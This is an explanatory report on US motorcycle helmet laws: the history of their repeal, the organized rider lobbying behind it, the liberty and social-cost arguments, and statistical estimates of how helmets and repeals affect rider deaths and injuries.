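The Congressional Research Service listed 20 states with universal helmet laws at the start of 2008. *Fact and Fiction Regarding Motorcycle Helmet Use, Associated Injuries, and Related Costs*, a medical review, counted 19 in 2018, after Michigan repealed its law. Missouri and Nebraska have since repealed theirs, leaving 17 states and the District of Columbia with universal laws. No state has adopted one since 2008.

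The count in the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets* (2026) matches that of the IIHS. Of the 30 partial laws, 17 cover only riders under 18 and 11 cover only those under 21. Delaware's covers riders under 19, and Missouri's covers those under 26. The three states with no law are Illinois, Iowa and New Hampshire. A court struck down Illinois's law in 1969. Iowa's law lasted ten months in the 1970s, and for part of that time nobody enforced it.

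Congress could soon reduce the number of helmet laws again, this time directly. On August 6, 2026, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana and Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, both Republicans and motorcycle enthusiasts, introduced the *Ride in Freedom Act* (2026) as S. 5274 in the Senate and H.R. 10067 in the House. It would bar the District of Columbia from requiring helmets on motorcycles or motor-driven cycles. The bills would override a local government's own rule, whereas in the 1970s Congress stopped a federal department from pressing states to have helmet laws.

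The Motorcycle Riders Foundation, a riders' lobby in Washington, supports the bills. Its vice president, Jay Jackson, told FOX 5 DC that riders often come to the capital to talk with elected officials and then have to follow a rule they may not have at home. A spokesperson for Van Orden's office presented the District as a starting point for loosening helmet laws around the country, according to *Republican Plan To Ban DC Helmet Laws First Step Toward Rolling Back* (Woodard, 2026). A repeal in Washington would not change any state's law, so it would mostly serve as an example.

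The office of Charles Allen, who chairs the D.C. Council's transportation committee, called the bill "an unserious and unsafe proposal." On November 16, 2026, the National Consumers League (2026) and 30 other groups wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. The groups included hospitals, medical societies and motorcycle organizations, so riders disagree about the bill. The letter's supporters point to 68 motorcyclists killed in the District in ten years, Austin reports. The House version went to the Oversight Committee and the Senate version to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, and both were still pending in mid-November. If they do not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

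### Did outside pressure make the laws fragile?

The rush to repeal after May 1976 suggests that many legislatures had wanted the highway money more than the helmet rule. A legislator who voted for a helmet law in 1968 could tell angry riders that the state would otherwise lose road money, and never had to persuade anyone that the law was right. Highway departments, road builders and others who spent the money presumably had the most at stake, and they had no reason to defend the law once Congress stopped tying the money to it.

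Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the way a law, once in force, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. Helmet laws easily create opponents, since riders have to obey them on every trip. They create some supporters too. In a survey of Idaho riders who had been injured in crashes, 77 percent favored some kind of mandatory helmet law. But these supporters were scattered and unorganized, and Idaho now requires helmets only for minors.

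Iowa fits this explanation best. Its law seems to have taken effect around September 1975, soon after the Secretary threatened the three holdouts, and had been repealed by July 1976. The law probably had little support within the state.

California fits too. It was the only state that passed no helmet law under the threat of losing 10 percent of its highway aid, and it now has a universal law. Washington repealed its law in 1977 and passed a universal one again in 1990, according to GHSA's *Motorcyclists* (2024). No federal penalty was in force that year, or in 2004 when Louisiana restored its law. Both laws are still in place, as one would expect if legislators defend laws they chose for themselves. Nebraska is a problem for this view. It had no helmet law when Lynn wrote in 1978, later adopted a universal one, and has now given that up as well.

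Most of the surviving universal helmet laws date from the years when states first risked losing federal highway money for not having one. Of the 17 states that require all riders to wear helmets, 13 passed helmet laws while that penalty was in force and still had them in January 1978. Tennessee's law dates from 1967, Vermont's from 1968 and Virginia's from 1970. A few of the 13 laws may have lapsed and returned since, but the others show that a law passed in response to federal pressure can last more than half a century.

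Public opinion does not seem to distinguish the states that kept their universal helmet laws from those that did not. Virginia kept its law, which 81 percent of motorcyclists and 92 percent of everyone else supported in a poll that Lynn reports. But majorities also favored a mandatory law in Wisconsin (62 percent of riders and 98 percent of car drivers) and Pennsylvania (55 percent of riders and 87 percent of the public), and both states now exempt adults. The states do not divide neatly by party either, since Republican Alabama and Democratic Massachusetts both have universal laws.

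Geography is a somewhat better explanation of which states still have universal helmet laws. The 17 states form three connected blocks: Washington, Oregon, California and Nevada; New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Vermont; and nine Southern states from Maryland to Louisiana. In 2008 Michigan bordered no other state with a universal law, and Nebraska bordered only Missouri. All three have since repealed their laws, leaving the Midwest with none. Neighboring states may have similar politics, or their legislators may copy one another. The clearest exception to the pattern is Pennsylvania, which repealed its law in 2003 although it borders four states that still have theirs.

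Local defenders may explain some of the difference. Virginia's safety office commissioned Lynn's review, which advised the legislature to leave the law unchanged. In Pennsylvania, the governor's traffic safety council published a critique of the riders' research in 1977, and the universal law lasted another 26 years. By the time it was repealed, insurers and a hospital council were also defending it, according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*. This evidence is thin because nobody seems to have compared the two groups of states properly. Lynn asked safety officials why their states had repealed, and all of them cited the riders' lobby. But Lynn asked only in states that had repealed, so the answers cannot show whether the lobby was weaker elsewhere.

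Some of the remaining laws may have survived as much because of procedure as because of support. A repeal bill has to get through committees, usually two chambers, and then past a governor, and it can fail at any of these points. Tennessee's law survived in 2011 because a House panel sent the repeal bill to summer study and the Senate sponsor asked to postpone it until the next year, according to Claims Journal (2011). The sponsor could bring it back, as sponsors in Missouri and Nebraska did with their bills for years. Defenders have to stop the bill every time, because a repeal is rarely reversed once it passes. Louisiana is the only state to have reversed one since 1997.

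## How motorcyclists' organizations persuaded legislatures

Sponsors brought repeal bills back year after year because organized riders kept asking them to. The best known group is ABATE, which the staff of the motorcycle magazine Easyriders founded in 1971, according to Reason's *Freedom Riders*. The name first stood for "A Brotherhood Against Totalitarian Enactments." Riders in other states started their own chapters, and some chapters later gave the letters a milder meaning. Committee minutes from the Montana Legislature (1987), for example, list the local chapter as American Bikers Aiming for Education.

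ABATE of Wisconsin's *Groups Coming Together* describes how riders organized in one state. Wisconsin's street riders thought the American Motorcyclist Association (AMA), which dates its work to 1924, was mostly for racers and off-road riders. In Madison, they met near the state capitol at a shop run by two brothers who belonged to a motorcycle club. Farther east, a travel agent held meetings at home, and that group joined ABATE in 1974. ABATE had 1,000 members within a year of starting. This resembles Olson's picture of a large lobby built from small groups whose members know each other.

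The Wisconsin groups quarreled for some years, but they learned legislative procedure. In 1977 a committee chairman in the Assembly refused to hold a hearing on repeal until the Senate had voted. ABATE of Wisconsin's *The Helmet People* recounts that two of the riders' leaders met the bills' sponsors and agreed to change the parts on eye protection and headlights, hoping that a bill about helmets alone would get a hearing sooner. The legislature passed the repeal, the governor vetoed it, and two thirds of each house voted to override. ABATE members had also testified in Congress in 1976 for a bill to end the federal penalty, which a Connecticut motorcycle club had persuaded Representative Stewart McKinney to write.

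Leaders of the state groups met in St. Louis in 1985 and founded the Motorcycle Riders Foundation to lobby in Washington for street riders. Its main issues that year were helmet laws, insurance rules and the right to modify a motorcycle, according to the Sturgis Motorcycle Museum's *Motorcycle Riders Foundation*. The foundation remains small, and Siviq's *Motorcycle Riders Foundation Inc*, a profile built from 2023 data, compares it with other nonprofits under $500,000.

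The AMA is much bigger. It had revenue of $15 million in 2011, when it hired former US senator Wayne Allard to run its lobbying (Williams 2011, *Former U.S. senator to lobby for Motorcyclist Association*). Its corporate members included Harley-Davidson and the North American divisions of Honda, Yamaha, Kawasaki and Suzuki, Schmitt (2012) reported for the safety news service FairWarning.

### What safety officials saw in the 1970s

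All the state safety officials Lynn surveyed blamed the riders' lobby for repeal, most often ABATE. Riders from inside and outside the state filled committee hearings, wrote letters, visited legislators and held large demonstrations. Several officials thought the crowds had misled legislators into believing many of their constituents wanted repeal.

The riders also submitted their own research. One paper relied on high school physics equations, and the riders claimed that helmets cause ear calluses that could lead to cancer. According to the officials, legislators had no time to check this material, and it made them doubt facts they had previously accepted, though it did not convince them that helmets were useless.

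One of the riders' claims came from a real study, which found that neck injuries among New York motorcyclists rose from 4 in the year before the helmet law to 14 in the year after. Lynn objected that such small numbers vary a lot by chance, and that nobody knew whether the injured riders had been wearing helmets. Deaths fell over the same period. James Baxter, a former lobbyist on motorcycle issues, told Reason that claims of this kind "have never been too well documented" but gave some legislators the excuse they wanted.

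The officials were not neutral, because their offices had defended the laws and lost, and blaming a noisy lobby was easier than admitting they had argued badly. Their account of the methods is more reliable than their explanation of the result, since riders describe the same crowded hearings and lobbying visits.

### How few votes it takes

Lynn compared the officials' answers with opinion polls. The Virginia poll covered 205 motorcyclists and 1,519 other people, and found 81 percent of the riders and 92 percent of the others in favor of the state's law. In Missouri, 70 percent of riders were in favor. In Utah, only 29 percent of riders wanted helmets required at all times, although 75 percent accepted a requirement at least above 35 miles per hour, which was the law there. A rider who told a pollster that he favored "a helmet law" might still oppose a universal one.

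National support for helmet laws may also have been weaker than Lynn's state polls suggest. In a 1978 Louis Harris poll, 57 percent of respondents said riders should choose whether to wear a helmet, according to Reason. By 2001, Harris found that 81 percent favored requiring helmets. Legislators who voted for repeal in the late 1970s may therefore not have been defying the public, but those who did so after 2000 almost certainly were.

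Even Virginia's large majority could lose if its members did not vote on the issue. Under the inequality for intensity, O × p > S × q, a small number of opponents could be enough to defeat it. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, 2 percent of whom ride, and its voters hold the same views as the Virginians in the poll. Suppose also that half of the riders who object to the law will vote on that issue alone, and that no other objectors will.

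- Riders who object: 18.5 percent of 2,000, or 370.
- Objectors who vote on the issue: half of 370, or 185.
- Supporters of the law: 1,620 riders and about 90,060 others, or roughly 91,700 people.
- Break-even share of supporters: 185 divided by 91,700, or about 0.2 percent.

The 185 riders outweigh the law's supporters unless more than about 1 supporter in 500 also votes based on it. If only a tenth of the objecting riders did so, they would cast 37 votes, and about 1 supporter in 2,500 would be enough to match them.

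The figure of one half is an assumption, but riders had reasons to care about helmet laws. A helmet is hot and heavy, and many riders see riding as part of who they are. Police can spot a bare head from blocks away, and the rider can't plausibly claim to have forgotten the helmet. An officer may also make the rider park the motorcycle and walk, while a driver without a seat belt can buckle up and drive on.

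But 185 votes are less than a fifth of 1 percent of the district, so they would change the result only in a very close race. Legislators probably worried more about angry riders campaigning against them. In the early 1990s, a Minnesota legislator whose helmet bill had failed complained that riders would "work very hard against you in your district." Minnesota's riders had already persuaded Governor Arne Carlson in 1990 to promise to veto any helmet law for adults.

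Only a small share of riders took part in this lobbying. Pennsylvania had 755,068 licensed motorcyclists in 2003, while ABATE there had about 7,000 members, according to *Repeal of the Pennsylvania motorcycle helmet law*. The group employed a full-time lobbyist and held an annual lobbying day at the capitol, along with a rally where prominent politicians spoke. The surgeon Robert Cherry, who wrote that commentary, thought legislators risked little by siding with the riders, because hardly any car drivers would change their vote over helmets.

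### Michigan and Florida

Michigan's riders won repeal of the state's universal helmet law in April 2012. A poll had found that 80 percent of the public wanted to keep the law, and the Brain Injury Association of Michigan led a coalition of over two dozen health and medical organizations against repeal. State safety officials predicted at least 30 more deaths a year. ABATE argued for personal liberty and said repeal would attract touring riders, who would spend money in the state.

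Governor Jennifer Granholm had vetoed two earlier repeal bills that the riders got through the legislature, according to Science-Based Medicine's *The cost of repealing mandatory motorcycle helmet laws*. The American Automobile Association and trauma doctors asked her successor, Rick Snyder, for another veto, but he signed the bill. The change of governor seems to explain the timing of the repeal better than any growth in the riders' strength. The riders contributed by persisting until a sympathetic governor took office and having a bill ready for him.

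Florida's universal helmet law lasted more than three decades before the legislature narrowed it in 2000. ABATE of Florida held a rally at the state capitol every year and found a sponsor in Senator Nancy Argenziano, whose bill failed repeatedly before it passed. Riders arrived in Tallahassee bareheaded, with a prearranged police escort, and rode out wearing helmets. PropertyCasualty360, an insurance trade publication, called the result a rare defeat for the state's insurers and health care industry. Both industries already had paid lobbyists in the capitol, but helmets were only one of their many issues, while ABATE lobbied mainly on helmets.

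Supporters of helmet laws sometimes organized as the riders had. After Caroline Found, a 17-year-old from Iowa City, died in a moped crash in 2011, four of her friends campaigned for a helmet law in Iowa. The legislature did not pass one. The friends had a strong personal reason to act but no organization that would keep reintroducing the bill for the next twenty years.

Motorcycle manufacturers could have paid for such an organization, but they encouraged customers to wear helmets and took no position on requiring them. Harley-Davidson told Schmitt that it supported safety but believed in "personal freedom" on helmets. Chuck Hurley, who had worked for the National Safety Council, told Reason that the companies were "cowed into silence" by their customers. But the largest companies also paid dues to the AMA, which lobbied against helmet laws.

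### Liberty and social cost

Riders mostly argued that competent adults should decide what risks to take, and their slogan was "Let those who ride decide." They stressed that they opposed compulsion and had nothing against helmets. A witness opposing a Montana helmet bill in 1987 told the committee that he always wore a helmet. The American Motorcyclist Association likewise encourages riders to wear helmets but opposes laws that require them to.

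Defenders of helmet laws answered that other people pay for a rider's injuries. Courts had encouraged this argument because it let them uphold the laws. The exception was *People v. Fries* (1969), in which the Illinois court held that the risk was the rider's own business, however good the law's intentions. In *Simon v. Sargent* (1972), a Massachusetts rider made the same claim in federal court and lost. The court reasoned that the public has an interest in the risk because it pays for the ambulance, the city hospital and sometimes unemployment benefits or support for the rider's family. The US Supreme Court affirmed the ruling without a written opinion.

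Some judges looked for a more direct harm to others. Wisconsin's highest court suggested in *Bisenius v. Karns* (1969) that a rider who lost control on a busy freeway could cause a pileup of a dozen cars. Flying gravel can indeed knock a rider off course, but Lynn conceded that a helmet rarely prevents a crash.

The public-cost argument for helmet laws has weaknesses. The American Motorcyclist Association's *Voluntary Helmet Use* cites a study in which injured motorcyclists relied on public money for their hospital bills less often than injured car drivers did. That comparison doesn't address how much more an unhelmeted rider costs than a helmeted one. The AMA's other reply, that the sums are tiny beside total health spending, is harder to dismiss. In 2008 NHTSA estimated that universal helmet use would have saved $1.3 billion in medical bills and lost productivity. That is a little over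 $4 a year for each American, too little to bring many taxpayers to a hearing, and much of the lost productivity falls on riders and their families.

In *Paternalism and its discontents* (2007), the public health scholars Jones and Bayer argue that defenders of helmet laws chose the wrong argument. In their view, talk of social cost disguised the real motive, which was to protect riders from their own decisions. Since defenders would not admit to paternalism, they never defended it, and riders' appeals to liberty went largely unanswered. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Senator James Jeffords of Vermont granted that unhelmeted riders cost money but said that poor diets did too, and asked whether the government should inspect kitchens. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York had compared helmets to compulsory vaccination, and Jeffords replied that an unvaccinated person endangers others. Moynihan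 then asked the General Accounting Office, which conducts studies for Congress, to review the evidence. Its 1991 report covered 46 studies that overwhelmingly favored helmet laws, but it did not address Jeffords's objection, which was not about whether helmets work.

*Harm and Helmets*, an article in political theory, similarly concludes that the financial cost of an accident does not by itself justify making people take precautions. Requiring the rider to wear a helmet, and not merely to pay for the accident, must also be justified by concern for the rider.

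There is some evidence that candor about paternalism can help. Weston (2023), in *Paternalism in Historical Context*, found that supporters of British helmet and seat belt laws from the 1950s to the early 1980s gained ground by arguing from social cost while openly accepting that some paternalism was reasonable. But the charge of paternalism hurt the seat belt law most, because it affected far more people, and ten years of regular debate made that law seem inevitable. Weston also describes no British equivalent of ABATE's state-by-state campaign, so the comparison cannot show that candor would have saved Michigan's law.

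Some of the riders' allies thought the argument from social cost was powerful. The National Motorists Association, which opposes seat belt laws, complains in its *NMA Seat Belt Laws Fact Sheet* that the riders' slogans sounded weak beside testimony from doctors and insurers about public costs. If that is right, Jones and Bayer may underrate the social cost argument.

### What each side gave up

The argument that the public pays for riders' injuries also suggested a compromise that defenders of helmet laws did not want, which was to let riders buy insurance instead. Several of the repeals after 1995 required adults who ride without a helmet to carry $10,000 of medical cover. Florida's $10,000 would pay for less than a quarter of the average cost of treating a head injury, which PropertyCasualty360 put at more than $45,000. Michigan required $20,000, which the helmet law's defenders said would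 not come close to covering a catastrophic injury. The insurance requirement gave legislators an answer to the complaint about public costs, but the public still bore most of them.

Age limits worked similarly. Jones and Bayer point out that by keeping helmets compulsory for the young, the riders' side accepted both that helmets save lives and that the state may protect people from bad judgment. Jones and Bayer hoped that public health officials could extend that principle to adults, but legislators may instead have concluded that such protection is only for children.

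Before Pennsylvania partly repealed its helmet law in 2003, the law's defenders cited the rise in deaths in states that had already changed theirs. Riders who opposed the law blamed those deaths on inexperience, and their bill kept helmets compulsory for adults who had held a license for less than two years or had not passed a safety course. The exemption therefore went to the riders the public was least likely to consider reckless.

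### What the lobbying records show

Federal disclosures record what the national groups spent. Schmitt reported the totals for the decade to 2012, using figures from the Center for Responsive Politics. Later filings come from HB Strategies (2024) and HB Strategies (2026), the firm that lobbies for the MRF. The MRF ended its in-house lobbying in October 2020, according to ProPublica. The figures for political action committees, which collect donations for candidates, come from ProPublica's pages *American Motorcyclist Political Action Committee*, including the one for the 2024 election cycle, and *Motorcycle Riders Foundation Political Active Cyclists (Mrf Pac)*.

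| | AMA | MRF |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying in the decade to 2012 | $3.8 million | $2.1 million |
| Fee to outside lobbying firm, April to June 2024 | | $30,000 |
| Fee to outside lobbying firm, April to June 2026 | | $20,000 |
| Committee receipts | $143,090 (2012 cycle); $41,651 (2024 cycle) | $350 (2026 cycle, to mid-year report) |
| Committee spending | $79,710 (2012 cycle); $23,000 (2024 cycle) | $1,204 (2026 cycle, to mid-year report) |

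Over that decade the AMA and the MRF together spent about $590,000 a year on federal lobbying. The AMA's total covers everything it lobbied on, so the share spent on helmets is unknown. The MRF's filings for the spring quarters of 2024 and 2026 cover police profiling of motorcyclists, fuel, the right to repair, and self-driving vehicles, but not helmets. The MRF, which fought helmet mandates, now wants federal standards for how automated vehicles detect motorcycles. The bill on the District of Columbia's helmet rule came in August 2026, after the last of those filings.

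These records miss most of the campaign, which took place in state capitols. Federal law does not require groups to disclose what they spend lobbying state legislators, and no one seems to have added up the states' filings. No published total covers what insurers and hospitals spent defending the laws, so nobody can say which side spent more.

Much of the riders' contribution was time, which does not appear on disclosure forms. Each year ABATE brings several thousand riders to the Texas capitol, where they knock on legislators' doors. If 3,000 of them each gave up a day worth $150, their time would be worth $450,000, more than three times what the AMA's political committee raised in the 2012 cycle. More than 100,000 people also used the AMA's tools to contact Washington from home during 2009, on issues including lead in children's motorcycles, according to Roadracing World's *100,000 AMA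 Members Have Contacted D.C. Lawmakers YTD* (2009).

### Keeping the regulator out of the statehouse

Riders also worked to limit what NHTSA could do in the states. ABATE of Wisconsin still complains about the "hired guns" the agency sent in the 1970s to argue against repeal. In 1995 and 1996, NHTSA set aside $330,000 to inform states that were considering helmet laws. It spent $149,000 of that on a paper and a video for state legislators titled "Without Motorcycle Helmets, We All Pay the Price," in which a trauma doctor compared helmets to a vaccine.

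The Motorcycle Riders Foundation obtained an early copy of a video by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and passed it around Congress as proof that the agency was using riders' taxes to lobby against them. Representative James Sensenbrenner of Wisconsin, Harley-Davidson's home state, took up the complaint. In 1998 Congress barred NHTSA from trying to influence state or local legislators on any pending bill, though its staff could still testify if officially invited.

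NHTSA could still publish research, and defenders of helmet laws continued to quote it. But ABATE members could visit legislators on any day of the session, while NHTSA, the federal agency with the best data, had to wait until someone asked for it.

The groups also watched for new federal pressure. In December 2011 Senator Frank Lautenberg of New Jersey planned to offer an amendment that would have cost states without a helmet law millions of dollars in highway money. The riders' groups heard about the plan and told their members to contact their senators. Lautenberg dropped the amendment before the committee could consider it.

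## What helmet laws and their repeal did to deaths and injuries

Defenders of helmet laws usually base their case mainly on rider deaths. The death figures are good evidence that repeal increases deaths, but several of the most quoted ones are too large for helmets alone to explain.

### How NHTSA arrived at 37 percent

A simple comparison of riders with and without helmets would mislead, because the two groups ride differently. Among riders killed in 2024, 70 percent of those with no alcohol in their blood were wearing a helmet, compared with 59 percent of those over the legal limit, according to NHTSA's *Motorcycles* (2026).

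Deutermann (2004), in *Motorcycle Helmet Effectiveness Revisited*, avoided this problem by looking only at motorcycles carrying two people. Because both people were in the same crash, speed, drinking and road conditions affected them alike. Deutermann took the fatal crashes of this kind from 1993 to 2002 and sorted them by whether the rider (the person steering), the passenger, both or neither wore a helmet.

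| Who wore a helmet | Rider deaths | Passenger deaths | Rider deaths per passenger death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,107 | 1,027 | 1.08 |
| Rider only | 71 | 85 | 0.84 |
| Passenger only | 141 | 59 | 2.39 |
| Both | 991 | 869 | 1.14 |

When the passenger had no helmet, a helmet on the rider cut rider deaths from 1.08 to 0.84 per passenger death, or 23 percent. When the passenger wore one, the rider's helmet cut the ratio from 2.39 to 1.14, or 52 percent. The two reductions average 37 percent. The equivalent figure for passengers is 41 percent, but far more riders than passengers die, so the weighted average for everyone is still 37 percent.

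The gap between 23 and 52 percent shows how rough the estimate is. Every comparison depends on the motorcycles where only one person wore a helmet, and those account for 356 deaths in ten years. In 1997, nine helmeted riders and five bareheaded passengers died, which taken literally would mean that helmets made riders 59 percent more likely to die. Pooling ten years of data reduces this chance variation but doesn't eliminate it.

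NHTSA's earlier estimate, from crashes between 1982 and 1987, was 29 percent. Deutermann credits the increase to better helmets, though with numbers this small some of it could be chance. *Motorcycle helmets and traffic safety* (Dee, 2009) also compared people on the same motorcycle and found a 34 percent reduction. A 2008 meta-analysis cited by the Washington Traffic Safety Commission found a 42 percent reduction.

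The 37 percent estimate covers deaths from every cause, so the IIHS total of 22,058 avoidable deaths does not depend on assuming that every unhelmeted rider died of a brain injury. *"Unhelmeted" Study Claims 22k Motorcycle Deaths*, in Ultimate Motorcycling, asked whether Teoh (2025) had made that assumption in *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States*. In the two-person comparison, a rider who would have died of chest injuries even with a helmet counts as a helmet failure, which is partly why the estimate is only 37 percent.

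NHTSA also uses the figure to estimate lives saved. If helmets save 37 of every 100 wearers who would otherwise die, then 63 helmeted deaths imply 37 survivors:

lives saved = helmeted deaths × 0.37 / 0.63.

NHTSA's latest published estimate, for 2017, is that helmets saved 1,872 people and would have saved 749 more if everyone had worn one. In 2024, 3,961 motorcyclists who died were wearing helmets and 2,045 were not. By the same formula, helmets saved roughly 2,300 people that year and could have saved about 760 more. The 2024 estimates exclude 222 deaths with no record of helmet use.

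In June 2023, observers found 73.8 percent of riders wearing a helmet that met the federal standard, the highest share on record. However, they saw only 945 riders, and Safe Home Alabama's *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2023* reports that the increase from 66.5 percent a year earlier was not statistically significant. Counting helmets of any kind, use was 94 percent in states with universal laws and 72 percent in other states, according to IIHS's *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws* (2025). Among riders and passengers who died in 2024, 11 percent in universal-law states and 48 percent in other states were not wearing helmets.

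### How much repeal could raise deaths

These figures make it possible to predict what a repeal should do. Let e be the effectiveness of a helmet and u the share of riders in crashes who are wearing one. If a crash kills a bareheaded rider with probability d, the average risk across all riders is d × (1 − e × u). When helmet use falls from u0 to u1 and nothing else changes, d cancels out, and deaths per crash change by the ratio

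(1 − e × u1) / (1 − e × u0).

In Michigan, helmet use among riders in crashes fell from about 93 percent to 71 percent after the 2012 repeal. If a helmet reduces a rider's risk of dying in a crash by 37 percent, that drop would lead to about 12 percent more deaths for the same number of crashes ((1 − 0.37 × 0.71) / (1 − 0.37 × 0.93) ≈ 1.12).

The formula also puts an upper limit on how much repeal could raise deaths per crash. If every rider wore a helmet before repeal and nobody did afterwards, the ratio would be 1 / 0.63, or 1.59, which is a 59 percent increase. No state has gone from everyone to no one. With the higher estimate of 42 percent for e, the maximum increase would be 72 percent.

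### What happened in the states

The earliest studies looked at states that passed helmet laws. In *An Instance of Effective Legal Regulation*, Robertson (1976) matched these states with similar states that had no such law, to avoid mistaking a national trend for the effect of a law, and concluded that the laws had worked. A 1991 federal review requested by Senator Moynihan, as quoted by NHTSA, found that death rates were most often 20 to 40 percent lower under universal laws than under partial laws or none.

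Most of the evidence on repeal comes from simple comparisons of one state before and after. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) made such comparisons for NHTSA, and The Auto Channel (2000) carried the Transportation Department's summary. *Evaluation of the repeal of motorcycle helmet laws in Kentucky and Louisiana* (Ulmer and Preusser, 2003) made similar comparisons. The table compares their results, and Michigan's, with the formula's predictions.

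| State and year of repeal | Helmet use before and after | Predicted rise in deaths | Reported rise in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, 1997 | 97% to 52% | 26% | 21% |
| Texas, 1997 | 97% to 66% | 18% | 31% |
| Kentucky, 1998 | 96% to 56% | 23% | over 50% |
| Louisiana, 1999 | about 100% to 52% | 28% | 100% |
| Michigan, 2012 | 93% to 71% | 12% | no change |

The rise in Arkansas was close to the prediction, and the rise in Texas was somewhat above it. Kentucky's 50 percent rise was about twice what the fall in helmet use would produce. Louisiana's 100 percent rise was above the maximum that lower helmet use could produce. For the actual fall in helmet use to explain it, helmets would have to prevent about two thirds of deaths, and no credible study has found an effect near that size.

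In January, Masood, Doyle and Simon (2026, *In Opposition to Senate Bill 195*) told Maryland legislators that rider death rates rose 35 percent in Florida, 50 percent in Kentucky and 100 percent in Louisiana after repeal. They also credited Maryland's 1992 helmet law with a 56 percent fall in deaths per registered motorcycle over five years. Helmet laws alone cannot explain the Louisiana rise or the Maryland fall, because going from no helmets to universal use would cut deaths by 37 percent. Safety groups still quote the Louisiana figure as though repeal caused all of it.

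### More motorcycles, more miles and older riders

Ulmer and Preusser acknowledged that some of the increase in deaths in Kentucky and Louisiana probably came from people riding more. Registrations grew by 20 percent over their study period. In Kentucky, 20 percent more motorcycles and a 23 percent higher risk of death per crash would together raise deaths by 48 percent, nearly the whole increase. The same calculation for Louisiana gives 54 percent, about half the increase there. The rest might be chance, since Louisiana had only a few dozen rider deaths a year, or it might reflect changes in who was riding and how.

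Motorcycle registrations nationwide rose 63 percent between 1997 and 2005, while rider deaths rose 115 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Deaths per registered motorcycle therefore rose by about a third, although most states did not change their helmet laws in those years.

Riders were also getting older. People aged 40 and over made up a quarter of the dead in 1995 and almost half in 2004, as former riders came back to motorcycling in middle age. Older riders are more likely to die in a given crash. Over the same period, the share of fatal crashes involving engines of 1,000 cubic centimeters or more rose from 30 to 41 percent. Drinking and speeding cannot explain the trend, because both became less common in fatal crashes.

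Dividing deaths by some measure of riding should remove the effect of growth, but the available measures give different results. Rider deaths fell 2.2 percent between 2023 and 2024. According to NHTSA, deaths per registered motorcycle rose by half a percent that year, while deaths per mile fell by 11 percent. Registrations include unused motorcycles. Mileage would be a better measure if the figures were reliable, but the official total jumped from 19.6 billion miles in 2021 to 23.8 billion in 2022, then dropped to 20.2 billion in 2023. Such a large increase in riding for a single year is hard to believe.

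Repeal may also increase motorcycle registrations. If some people take up riding because they no longer need a helmet, their deaths result from the repeal, but dividing deaths by registrations partly hides them. The death rate measures how much riskier riding has become for the average rider. A legislator who wants to know how many more people will die in the state should look at total deaths, after allowing for the growth in riding that would have happened without repeal.

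Missouri shows how much it matters to allow for the national trend. Rider deaths there rose 35 percent, from 123 in 2019 to 166 in 2021, the first full year after repeal, although Masood and colleagues put the rise at 26 percent. Deaths nationwide rose 22 percent over the same period, so Missouri's 2021 total was about 11 percent higher than if it had followed the national trend. That is a plausible effect for a partial repeal, and less than a third of the 35 percent rise.

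The same testimony cites preliminary state data showing that Nebraska's motorcyclist deaths in 2024 were 32 percent above the five-year average. NHTSA's count for that year, which it may still revise, is 32 motorcyclists killed, only eight of whom were not wearing a helmet. If helmets would have saved 37 percent of those eight, the drop in helmet use caused about three deaths. The toll may grow as more riders stop wearing helmets, but most of the first year's increase had other causes.

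### Florida, Michigan and injuries short of death

Kyrychenko and McCartt (2006) found that the death rate rose about 25 percent after Florida changed its helmet law in 2000. IIHS lists this as a rate per registered motorcycle, although the study's title refers to death rates in crashes. Unlike total deaths, either rate accounts for much of the growth in riding. If Florida's riders gave up helmets about as readily as Louisiana's, the formula predicts a 28 percent rise. Florida is therefore perhaps the clearest case of repeal having roughly the effect that the two-person comparison predicts.

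Florida still required riders under 21 to wear helmets, but many stopped wearing them. The Washington Times (2005) reported that deaths in that age group nearly tripled in three years. Masood and colleagues report what seems to be the same finding more narrowly, as a 188 percent increase in deaths among under-21s who were not wearing helmets. On either account, exempting adults seems to have weakened the rule for younger riders too. Hospital admissions of motorcyclists with head injuries rose 82 percent, and the cost of hospital care for motorcycle injuries rose from $21 million to $44 million in the 30 months after the change.

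Opponents of helmet laws can cite Michigan, where Carter and colleagues (2017) found no change in deaths after repeal, though they did find more head injuries and more operations to treat them. One reason is that helmets prevent head injuries more effectively than deaths. A 2008 review found that they cut the risk of head injury by 69 percent and the risk of death by 42 percent.

The other reason is that Michigan has too few motorcyclist deaths in a year to settle the matter. A separate estimate in the Maryland testimony implies that about 124 motorcyclists died in Michigan in 2012. A rise of 12 percent is 13 or 14 deaths, and chance typically moves a count of that size by about 11 in either direction. "No change" in Michigan is therefore compatible with both no effect and the effect the formula predicts.

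Later work on Michigan has focused on hospital costs. American College of Surgeons' *Repeal of Universal Motorcycle Helmet Laws Linked to 26% Increase* (2026) describes a study of 19,685 crash patients treated between 2009 and 2015. The study compared Michigan with Wisconsin, Minnesota, Kansas and Colorado, whose laws did not change, a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison. Repeal was associated with a 26 percent increase in inpatient costs, or $5,785 more per patient. Auto insurance was not the main payer for about a third of the patients, so public programs and hospitals often covered the extra cost.

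Olsen, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Motorcycle helmet effectiveness in reducing head, face and brain injuries*, linked police reports on 73,759 riders in crashes across 11 states to hospital records and found a similar split between injuries and deaths. Helmet use was 88 percent in universal-law states and 42 percent in partial-law states. Of the riders who needed medical care, 21 percent had head injuries in universal-law states and 30 percent in partial-law states. Deaths recorded on the crash report were almost identical, at 3.4 percent of riders in universal-law states and 3.5 percent in partial-law states, although the formula predicts about 25 percent more in the partial-law states.

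This fits poorly with the 37 percent estimate, but the two groups of states differed in other ways. Where the records covered it, more of the crashes in universal-law states happened in rural areas (31 percent, against 17 percent in partial-law states) and involved speeding (17 percent against 10), both of which make a crash deadlier. The comparison's range of uncertainty also extends to 20 percent more deaths under partial laws. Olsen and colleagues report that 44 percent of the young riders still covered by a partial law wore helmets, against 81 percent of riders under 21 in universal-law states.

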